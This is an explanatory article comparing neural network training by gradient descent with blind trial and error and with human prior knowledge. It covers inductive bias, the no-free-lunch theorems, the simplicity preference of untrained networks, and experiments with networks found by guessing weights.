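# Neural network training as search, compared with the prior knowledge humans bring to learning

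## Search, built-in assumptions and prior knowledge

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically by comparing the network's answers on example data with the right ones, and changing the weights until its answers match well enough. Language models, image recognisers and game-playing programs are all made this way, and the largest have many billions of weights.

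People often describe neural network training as a search because it looks for weights that fit the data, and some go further and call it trial and error from a blank slate. Humans seem to learn differently. Someone learning an unfamiliar game already knows that objects still exist when out of sight, that actions have effects and that opponents want to win, and this knowledge rules out most of what they might otherwise try. How much the two kinds of learning differ depends on what training does at each step and on what assumptions any learner needs before it can learn from data.

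### Weights, error and the backward pass

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture specifies which units connect, what each computes and which connections share a weight. It stays fixed while training changes the weights.

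A simple network might have two units in a row with one weight each, 0.5 and 1. If the input is 2, the first unit outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the second outputs 1 × 1 = 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4.

Training works backwards from the output to find how each weight affects the error. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so the error falls as the output rises. The second weight multiplies a 1, so its slope is −4 × 1 = −4. The first unit's output is multiplied by the second weight, which is 1, so the slope of the error with respect to that unit's output is also −4. The first weight multiplies the input 2, so its slope is −4 × 2 = −8. The gradient consists of the slopes for the two weights, −8 and −4.

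Gradient descent then moves every weight a little against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second from 1 to 1.2. The output becomes 2.16 and the error drops from 4 to about 0.71. A second step, with slopes recalculated at the new weights, brings the error to about 0.0005. Real training follows the same rule. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives it as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁), meaning that the new weights are the old weights minus the step size times the gradient. Real training starts from random weights, and the error L covers many examples at once.

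The backward chain of multiplications is called backpropagation. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) note that several researchers invented it independently, and that it became popular mainly through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986). Researchers disagree about whether brains could do anything similar.

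### What a direction is worth

In blind trial and error, one changes the weights at random, runs the network on the data again, and keeps the change if the error fell. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton traces a version of this idea to Alan Turing, who imagined a learner that starts from random connections and changes them under reward and punishment. Hinton says the method works, but extremely inefficiently.

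This kind of search is inefficient because each try yields only a single score for the whole set of weights, with no indication of which weights helped. One could change the weights one at a time, but as Baydin and colleagues point out, the number of evaluations then grows in proportion to the number of weights. If one evaluation took a thousandth of a second, a network with a billion weights would need about eleven and a half days to prepare a single step. Backpropagation needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back, though it has to store the intermediate results. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, describes the difference in terms of information. For n weights, evaluating the error gives one number, while computing the gradient gives n numbers and takes only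 a small constant multiple of the same computing.

Geometry shows how much a searcher loses by not having the gradient. We can picture a change to d weights as an arrow in d dimensions. For small changes of a fixed length, the best arrow points against the gradient, and any other arrow achieves a share of that improvement equal to the cosine of the angle between the two. We can choose the axes so that the first one lies along the best direction. The cosine for a random arrow of length 1 is then the arrow's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and every direction is equally likely, so each square averages 1/d and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size.

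The typical cosine between a random step and the best step is about 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. That is 0.1 with 100 weights and about 0.00003 with a billion. With a billion weights, a random step therefore achieves roughly 1/32,000 of what the best step of the same length would, and half the time it increases the error. By a bound in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019), the chance that a random direction among a billion weights reaches a cosine of even 0.001 is below one in 10²¹⁷. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) reports an average cosine of about 0.0003 for random directions in a six-layer image classifier with 1,024 units per layer. Such a network has seven or eight million weights, so 1/√d is between 0.0003 and 0.0004, which is close to the measured value.

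Searching without the gradient takes more evaluations than the cosine suggests. The error slopes less steeply along a random line than along the gradient, by a factor of about √d, and because the error surface curves, the safe step is shorter by about the same factor. Together, these effects multiply the number of evaluations needed by about d. Gasnikov and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for smooth, bowl-shaped error functions: over a wide range of target accuracies, doing without the gradient multiplies the number of evaluations by d, and no gradient-free method can avoid this. The error functions of neural networks are not bowl-shaped, so the theorem is only a guide here.

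Sampling complete sets of weights at random, instead of taking small random steps, can be far less efficient than gradient descent. *Gradient descent in Gaussian random fields as a toy model for high-dimensional optimisation in deep learning* (2018) models the error as a smooth random landscape. Random sampling would need more than 10⁴¹ tries to match one gradient step of the best length when there are 500 weights, but only about three when there is one weight. Real networks can differ a great deal from this landscape. Guess and check, which draws complete sets of weights until one fits the data, can succeed where such sets are common.

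The 1/√d figure concerns only angles. If every weight receives a random change of the same typical size, the length of the whole change grows as √d and cancels the shrinking cosine. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) prove that the gain from the best of N such changes then grows roughly as √(2 log N), regardless of the number of weights, provided the changes are small enough that the error responds in proportion. Random search close to an already trained model is therefore not hopeless, but it is slow. By that formula, going from 100 tries to 10,000 raises the expected gain by only about 40 percent, and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do not propose random search as a replacement for gradient descent.

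Gradient descent counts as a search in the broad sense of trying candidates and keeping those that score better. It chooses each candidate by calculating how every weight contributes to the error, rather than by guessing blindly.

### Why no learner can do without assumptions

The goal of training is generalisation, which means correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Fitting the data, however efficiently, does not by itself determine what the answers to those cases should be.

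Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to show why. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes 2³ = 8 possible bowls. A rule labels each of the eight bowls as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If a learner has tried six bowls and found none of them tasty, 252 of the rules conflict with at least one of these results. The remaining four differ only in how they label the two untried bowls.

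| Surviving rule | Seventh bowl | Eighth bowl | Error of the guess "neither is tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| 2 | not tasty | tasty | 1/2 |
| 3 | tasty | not tasty | 1/2 |
| 4 | tasty | tasty | 1 |

The surviving hypotheses split evenly on each of the two untasted bowls. Every guess about these bowls, from neither being tasty to both being tasty, therefore has an average error of 1/2, so the learner has learned nothing about the seventh bowl from tasting six bad ones.

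The examples teach something only if the learner already had a reason to favour some rules. If it gives rule 1, the simplest, a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, it can predict "not tasty" for the seventh bowl with a confidence of 0.8, and the expected error of its first guess falls from 1/2 to 1/5. That improvement is real only if the world produces simple rules about that often.

David Hume had raised the general problem in 1739. Bread has nourished us so far, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, this expectation rests on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish the principle, since nature could change course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, since every argument from experience already relies on it.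 Hume concluded that we form such expectations through custom, which he counted among the natural instincts. On his account, people too learn by relying on an assumption they did not reach by reasoning.

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a machine that considers every possible function, and rules out only those that conflict with its examples, can do no better on new cases than a table of those examples. To generalise, it needs a bias. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. This is now usually called inductive bias, and the term does not imply prejudice or error.

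David Wolpert proved the general result in the 1990s, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* and related papers. Under his no-free-lunch theorem, all learners have the same average error if one counts only errors on unseen cases and weights every possible target function equally. Loosely speaking, for any two learners, the first beats the second on as many targets as the second beats the first. Even picking the method that did best on held-out data is no better, on this average, than picking the one that did worst. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a counterpart for search, in which losses on other problems offset any gains a method makes on one class of problems. A search for low values does no better by heading downhill than uphill if all landscapes count equally.

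The theorem's conclusion depends on weighting all targets equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this assumes from the start that learning is impossible, since the examples then carry no evidence about anything else. So the theorem does not show that all learners are equally good in the real world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that it was never an argument for equal weights. He concludes from the mathematics that a learner's success depends on how well its preferences match the problems it encounters.

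Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use compression to examine how uneven those problems are. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ strings of a given length can be shortened by 100 bits or more, so if all strings were equally likely, a dataset would almost never compress that much. Real data do compress, and they used trained networks to encode the labels of image collections and ordinary tables in far less space than random labels would be expected to need. They also rearranged tables about flight delays and advertising clicks as images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and could still guarantee much of the networks' accuracy on new rows. A broad preference for simple patterns seems to work well in fields that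 have little else in common.

Wolpert had warned that observing that the world is uneven is not enough to choose a learner, because the learner has to match the unevenness. The compression results are some evidence of such a match, but they cannot establish it fully because they concern datasets that people have already collected. Extending them to the next dataset requires the kind of inference Hume described, from bread that has nourished us to the next loaf, and human learners have to make that inference too.

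### Where the assumptions sit

Assumptions can enter a machine at four points, of which the architecture is the most visible. A convolutional network, for many years the standard design for images, processes small patches of a picture instead of the whole at once. The blog Caches to Caches explains that this greatly reduces the number of free weights and restricts what the network can learn.

When several solutions fit the data equally well, the training method also affects which one a network learns. Suppose a network adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and its only example has the inputs 1 and 1 and the answer 2. The weights 2 and 0 fit this perfectly, as do 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at 1 and 1. For the new inputs 1 and 0, the network will therefore output 1, where the other two solutions would give 2 and 0. According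 to Vardi, in networks of this simple additive kind, gradient descent with small steps finds the weights closest to its starting point among all those that fit. For the networks in practical use, researchers only partly understand which solutions training tends to produce.

Data also carry assumptions, because people decide what to collect and how to present it. An engineer who adds a mirror image of every photograph builds in the assumption that left and right do not matter. Instead of starting from random weights, a network can start a new task with weights from pretraining, a first, broad round of training on very large data. What it learned in pretraining then affects how it learns from the next few examples.

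A person's assumptions come from the genome and from earlier experience. Philosophers argued about how much each contributes long before genetics. *What is there in the neural network before learning happens ?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes John Locke's picture of the mind as white paper and Gottfried Leibniz's reply that it is more like veined marble, which suits some statues better than others. Developmental psychologists now find that infants have basic expectations about objects, space, number and agents, which they call core knowledge. Adults add decades of learning to these expectations, so an adult facing a new task is more comparable to a pretrained network than to one with random weights.

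Search and built-in assumptions also overlap, since some of what a network has "built in" comes from earlier trial and error by its engineers. Gordon and desJardins treat the selection of a bias as a search in its own right, and engineers often work that way. According to Caches to Caches, they usually choose between five layers and six by trying both and keeping the one that performs better.

Comparing networks with people therefore raises three questions. The first is whether training is a search and, if so, what guides it. The second is whether training is free of assumptions. The oatmeal example shows that in principle it is not, but leaves open how strong the assumptions of actual networks are and which part of the system holds them. The third and hardest question is how those assumptions compare with people's in content, origin and the amount of experience they save.

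## What a network prefers before any training

Researchers can measure a network's built-in bias without training it. They give it random weights and record its output for every possible input, which together define a function. They repeat this many times with new random weights. If some functions come up far more often than others, the network is biased towards them before any training.

### Random weights do not produce random functions

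A single unit with two inputs, a and b, shows the effect on a small scale. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is above zero and 0 otherwise, where x, y and z are its weights. There are four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. In a comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a summary of work by an Oxford researcher, a reader calculated how often three of them appear when each weight is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. The unit always outputs 1 in 13 cases out of 48, computes "a or b" in 2 and computes "a and b" in 1. An even split would give each function 3 cases. Many more weight settings produce "always 1" than "a and b", which needs a negative z that x and y can outweigh together but not separately.

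Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran the same kind of experiment on a small but real network. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The share of samples that give a function f estimates P(f), the total probability of all the weight settings that make the network compute f. P(f) is the network's prior over functions.

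Some functions came up again and again in the experiment. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat one. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7 × r). By that formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1 percent of all draws, some 4 × 10³⁶ times its share if all functions were equally likely. The top 2⁶⁴ functions account for about half of the total probability, though they make up only one in 2⁶⁴ of all functions.

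The formula implies that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws reveal little about functions rarer than one in ten billion. The part of the curve that the draws cover hardly changed when the random weights came from a different distribution.

### Simple functions are the common ones

The functions that come up often are simple. As with datasets, the standard measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's whole list of answers. It is very low for a function that always answers 0 and usually close to the maximum for one whose answers are decided by coin flips.

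No program can calculate K for every list, so Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which is related to the method used in zip files. This measure scans the 128 answers in a fixed order and counts the new patterns. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability.

The relation between probability and complexity takes the form of a ceiling:

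P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling, so 20 extra bits lower it about a millionfold. The formula comes from a general result about processes that turn random inputs into outputs, and it also describes how RNA sequences fold. The result gives the form a preference will take if a process has one, but doesn't prove that a given process does. Because the formula sets only a ceiling, a simple function can still be rare.

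Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* why the strength of the preference matters. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a preference for simple functions has to offset the far larger number of complex ones. The table below shows the chance of drawing a function of a given complexity in an idealised seven-input case, where half of all functions have a complexity of 128 bits, a quarter have 127, and so on.

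| Complexity in bits | Number of functions | All functions equally likely | Probability proportional to 2^(−K/2) | Probability proportional to 2^(−K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 10⁻³⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.8% |
| 64 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8% |
| 128 | 2 × 10³⁸ | 50% | 29% | 0.8% |

With the half-strength preference, any particular 10-bit function is about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as any particular 128-bit one, but random draws still almost never give a simple function because complex functions are so much more numerous. At full strength, the preference cancels this difference in numbers, and every level of complexity is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution like this in a network with ordinary starting weights.

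### From random networks to trained ones

A preference found in random networks might disappear during training. To test this, Mingard and colleagues needed a network whose preference they could weaken. The usual ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero, were unsuitable because the preference of a ReLU network barely changes with the size of its weights. The team instead used a ten-layer network of tanh units, which squash every sum into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights of such a network are large, it enters what researchers call the chaotic regime, in which each layer magnifies small differences between inputs and similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs.

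The experiment compared random starting weights with a typical size of 1 and of 8. At size 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex ones. The experimenters trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they answered all 64 correctly, then tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the size-8 version did significantly worse. It tended to find functions more complex than the target, while the size-1 version tended to find simpler ones. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training answers, and a learner that picked evenly among them did no better than chance.

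Large starting weights could also have disturbed the training itself. Mingard and colleagues therefore calculated what the prior alone would predict, using Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here S is the training data, and P(S | f) is 1 if the function f fits all of it and 0 otherwise. The data therefore only eliminate functions, and the remaining ones keep their prior relative odds. The calculation groups functions by complexity. For each level, it multiplies the level's prior probability by the chance that its most accurate functions fit the training examples. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, its chance of fitting 64 examples is about 1 in 850.

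The prediction closely followed the complexities of the functions that training found from 1,000 random starts, for both sizes of weights, three target functions and several amounts of data. This is good evidence that the prior, rather than a side effect of large weights on training, explains most of the difference. But the calculation requires the target function, which a learner does not have, and it predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which function it is.

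An earlier paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), compared individual functions. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The researchers trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights and recorded each trained network's answers on 100 new images, which could be answered in about 10³⁰ ways. They wanted to compare these answers with those of random networks that happened to fit all 10,000 training images. Finding such networks by chance would take far too long, so they approximated them with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of random networks with infinitely wide layers.

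The two methods shared 913 combinations of answers. These made up 97.70 percent of the results of gradient descent and 99.96 percent of the results of random sampling, and a few tens of them accounted for 90 percent of both. The two methods' probabilities for each combination were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Gradient descent made slightly more errors on average, 1.88 percent against 1.61 percent. The experimenters found similar but looser agreement for film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing. When they added a component that helps with images, the most accurate common combination became more likely under both methods.

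Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because both methods are accurate and fewer than 170,000 of the 10³⁰ combinations contain three errors or fewer. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the agreement largely means that both methods get the same few images wrong at similar rates. One would still expect this if the preference lies mainly in the network. The researchers conclude that gradient descent is not the main source of the preference, although settings such as the batch size cause smaller differences.

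If a network's prior already favours the right kind of function, guessing may sometimes work. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when the target is simple, it may take only a few random draws to fit the data.

### Which components prefer simplicity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks do not inherently prefer simple functions. They gave networks with random weights two coordinates as input and displayed the outputs as a greyscale image, in which a simple function looks smooth and a complex one looks like noise. Nearly every ReLU network produced a smooth image, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. Networks with tanh or sine units produced much more complex images as depth and weight size increased.

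Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, pushed strongly towards simplicity, while components that multiply internal signals together pushed towards complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect. The same components also changed the output of an untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With its standard components it produced fairly repetitive sequences, and replacing its usual units with tanh or sine units made them less repetitive.

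Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between smooth and rapidly varying functions. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but without such a preference it was practically useless.

These findings are compatible with the tanh experiments, in which the preference for simplicity also depended on the size of the weights. But they are evidence against the preference being a property of neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers kept the designs that worked on real data, where simple patterns are common.

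### When a preference for simplicity hurts

A preference for simplicity helps only if the target is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network generalised poorly when the target was a complex, random-looking function, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

Networks can also struggle with targets that follow a clear rule. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers, each labelled according to the remainder when its sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks could fit the training examples in all three versions but labelled new examples correctly only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other units solved all three once the experimenters tuned them towards more complex functions, and the harder versions needed more tuning. Other types of unit failed even after tuning, so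 matching the complexity of the target is not enough.

In ordinary applications, a bigger danger is a simple pattern that happens to fit. In another of their experiments, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and in the training data both the digit and the colour indicated the right answer. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour. Networks recognised the digit best when they preferred a medium level of complexity, and did worse when they preferred more. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues more generally that a simple solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably exploits a superficial feature, and will fail when the data change. It proposes testing a dataset with a deliberately limited network. If even that network does well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

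### Deep learning as a search over programs

Some researchers see the preference for simplicity as part of a broader view, in which training a network amounts to searching for a short program, built from simple reusable steps, that reproduces the data. They think the network generalises because a short program is likely to have captured the rule behind the data.

The ideal behind this view is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It gives every possible program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. It discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote of the rest. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both fit, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. Over any sequence, the method's total error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount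 that depends on the predictor's complexity. However, no computer can carry it out exactly.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found an algorithm inside a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised the training examples, and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. By then, its weights represented the numbers as positions on a circle and added them as angles. Training can therefore produce a compact method, but this training included a penalty on large weights, and researchers have rarely been able to decode a network so completely. The random-weight experiments cannot settle how common such methods are, because P(f) concerns only the answers a network gives, so a memorised table of 128 answers and a short formula that produces them count as the same function.

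The evidence for a preference for short programs is weaker than the term "Kolmogorov complexity" suggests. Lempel-Ziv compression detects repeated patterns, while a short program can use any regularity. Commenters on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* raised this objection, and a reply that appears to be Mingard's agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and for a list of only 128 answers, the choice of language can affect that length more than the differences between functions do.

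The parity function shows that simplicity for a network differs from simplicity in Solomonoff's method. The function outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. A very short program can compute it, so Solomonoff's method would give it a high prior probability, but Teney and colleagues note that it is difficult for standard architectures. This is consistent with the formula for P(f), which sets only an upper bound.

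*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a more basic objection. For any predictor, one can define a description language in which the functions it favours have short descriptions. Every predictor therefore favours simplicity in some sense, and the paper doubts that treating this particular prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's is useful or even meaningful. The objection does not undermine the narrower finding that ReLU networks favour functions that compress well, because the compression method was chosen independently of the networks. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the 2025 paper, left open whether the links to Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound".

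Experiments on larger networks have not settled the question. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on the output of random programs, and transformers, the architecture behind language models, predicted it best. The transformers did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length, which may be due to how they represent position. But the preference for short programs was in the training data. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network trained on enough data from such a source will approach Solomonoff's predictions if it minimises its error, whatever it preferred at the start. They also prove that a small shortfall from the ideal can cause large errors in environments with low prior probability.

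*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also cites a finding by Wan and Mei (2025) that language models improve more when trained on examples they had predicted badly. This is weak support, because gradient descent generally makes larger corrections where the error is larger. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison to Solomonoff induction in its title.

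The penalty on large weights offers a more promising explanation. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that preferring the smallest weights that fit the data amounts to a strong preference for short programs. The argument applies to the best solution under such a penalty, which gradient descent may not find. Searching through programs one by one takes exponentially long, and neither this argument nor the random-weight experiments explains how gradient descent would find a short program so much faster.

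Small Boolean tasks are a poor guide to large models in other ways too. The comparisons required retraining a network thousands or even a million times, which is practical only for small networks. Mingard and colleagues could not carry out the full Bayesian calculation for their tests on photographs and digits, so they relied on similar trends instead. They also studied only tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, mostly with networks that fit every training example. Their method leaves out most of what a network learns about which features of its input matter. They expect this learning to be important on large datasets, and they attribute much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to preferences that come from the training method rather than from the untrained network.

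## Networks found by guessing weights until they fit

Guess and check is the plainest form of trial and error that can train a network. It works like this:

1. Draw every weight at random, for example evenly from between −1 and 1.
2. Run the network on the training examples.
3. Keep the network if every answer is right. Otherwise throw away all the weights and return to step 1.

Each guess is independent of the earlier ones. If a network found this way does well on new cases, gradient descent cannot be the reason, so the architecture and the distribution of the random weights must already make the right kind of function more likely.

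The two-input unit from the previous section, which outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is above zero, shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data are the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), both with correct output 1. The unit can compute only three functions that fit these data. "Always 1" takes up 13/48 of the weight space, and two functions that output 0 for one of the unseen pairs take up 2/48 each. A random draw fits with probability 17/48, so guessing takes about three tries on average and ends with "always 1" in 13 cases out of 17. If that is the true rule, the network found will be correct on 88 percent of the unseen pairs on average, even though the procedure does not look for simple rules.

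The volume hypothesis holds that real networks behave in the same way. If w is a complete set of random weights, the hypothesis says that for some small error ε,

P(test error of w ≤ ε | training error of w = 0) ≈ 1

When weights are drawn uniformly from a fixed range, this probability is the volume of weight settings that fit the data and generalise, divided by the volume of all settings that fit the data. Supporters usually also claim that gradient descent generalises well for the same reason, and that its own biases matter much less.

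*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* argues against treating volume as a basic explanation, because whether a network generalises depends on the target as well as on the training data. If the true rule for the two-input unit were "1 when the inputs are equal", the same weights would fit the same two examples, but their expected accuracy on the unseen pairs would be 12 percent. On this view, good solutions occupy a large volume because of the preference for simple functions, and only when the target is simple.

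### The first experiments

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it on images. The network had to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits, or two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional design, with more than 10,000 weights, and it had between 2 and 32 training examples. They showed that this network could fit the training examples and still get all 10,000 test images wrong.

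Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check reached about the same test accuracy as stochastic gradient descent and did much better than linear models. The similarity to gradient descent depended on comparing only networks with similar errors, measured after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. They rescaled the weights because, once a network answers every training example correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number makes its answers more confident and lowers its measured error without changing any answer. They acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this matching, since most of the networks found by guessing had higher errors.

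For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that need no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes to the best network found so far. Their conference presentation covers tests with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 examples, and tests on more varied photographs with five examples per class. Accuracy was again comparable to that of gradient descent. However, they noted that these experiments do not test the volume hypothesis directly. Both methods improve a candidate step by step, so the networks they find are not random samples from all the networks that fit the training data.

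### Why guessing works only for tiny data sets

If a random network fits the data with probability p, guess and check needs 1/p tries on average. To estimate p roughly, suppose each answer were a coin flip. A network would then fit n examples from two classes with probability 1/2ⁿ, so guess and check would need about 65,000 tries for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, the probability falls to 1/10ⁿ, and 30 examples would take 10³⁰ tries.

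Guessing a real network's weights can take fewer or more tries than coin flips would suggest. Random weights tend to produce simple functions, which makes simple targets easier to find. But many random networks give the same answer to every image, and a training set with both classes rules them all out, so guessing can take longer when the set is very small.

Guessing weights is far from practical for language models. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied a small trained language model with 31 million weights. They estimated that weights drawn at random from its starting distribution would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of reproducing its behaviour almost exactly. This gives an idea of how small such probabilities can be, but the chance of guessing an equally good language model is higher, because the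 estimate excludes models that predict text just as well but differently.

A smaller search space makes trial and error more practical. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) describes a method that first searches for representations, the patterns of activity that a network's intermediate layers should produce for the training examples. An evolutionary search varies a population of candidates and keeps the better ones over many generations. Gradient descent, rather than guessing, then finds weights that reproduce the chosen patterns. The resulting networks approached the accuracy of ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. More computation in the search improved the networks up to a limit.

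### What the first comparison missed

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guessing experiments and found two problems with them. The first was that Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights for gradient descent uniformly from between −1 and 1, which made them much larger than usual for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training examples correctly, its measured error is close to zero. The gradient is then close to zero too, and training practically stops.

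Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 copies of LeNet to tell zeros from sevens, using 16 examples. With the original starting weights, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for guess and check. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer's weights does not change any classification in a network of ReLU units without added constants. Both kinds of network fitted the training data perfectly, but with standard starting weights, gradient descent made less than a quarter as many test errors as guessing.

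The second problem was with the rescaled error, which Chiang and colleagues had used to argue that wider networks contain a larger share of good solutions. Peleg and Hein showed that this rescaling is unsuitable for comparing networks of different widths. When they instead divided each output by an estimate of how sharply the network's output can change with its input, the trend reversed. Since the result could depend on the choice of rescaling, they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy.

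Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training examples and three architectures. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, while those found by guessing had about the same accuracy at every width. Width also hardly changed the chance that a random network fitted the data. Adding layers made networks found by guessing generalise worse, and those trained by gradient descent did worse or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of width to gradient descent and the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when there is enough data.

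Another test started gradient descent from networks found by guessing. These networks already fitted every training example, yet further training improved nearly all of them on new images. Gradient descent therefore moved from typical solutions towards better and rarer ones.

### The implicit bias of gradient descent

Researchers call this kind of preference the implicit bias of gradient descent. Vardi describes it as a tendency to reach solutions that generalise well, even though the error function has no term that favours them. In Peleg and Hein's networks, the bias was towards larger margins, the distances between training examples and the boundary where the network's answer changes.

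A one-dimensional case shows why margins could matter. Suppose a classifier has seen an example at position 2 with the answer "no" and one at position 6 with the answer "yes". Any boundary between 2 and 6 fits both. Guess and check keeps the first one it draws, which may be at 2.1, where a "no" at 2.2 would be misclassified. Gradient descent with the usual error function for classification keeps adjusting the weights after the boundary fits, because the error falls as the answers to both examples become more confident. In the long run the boundary approaches 4, the midpoint. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent with this kind of error function approaches the largest margin whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes.

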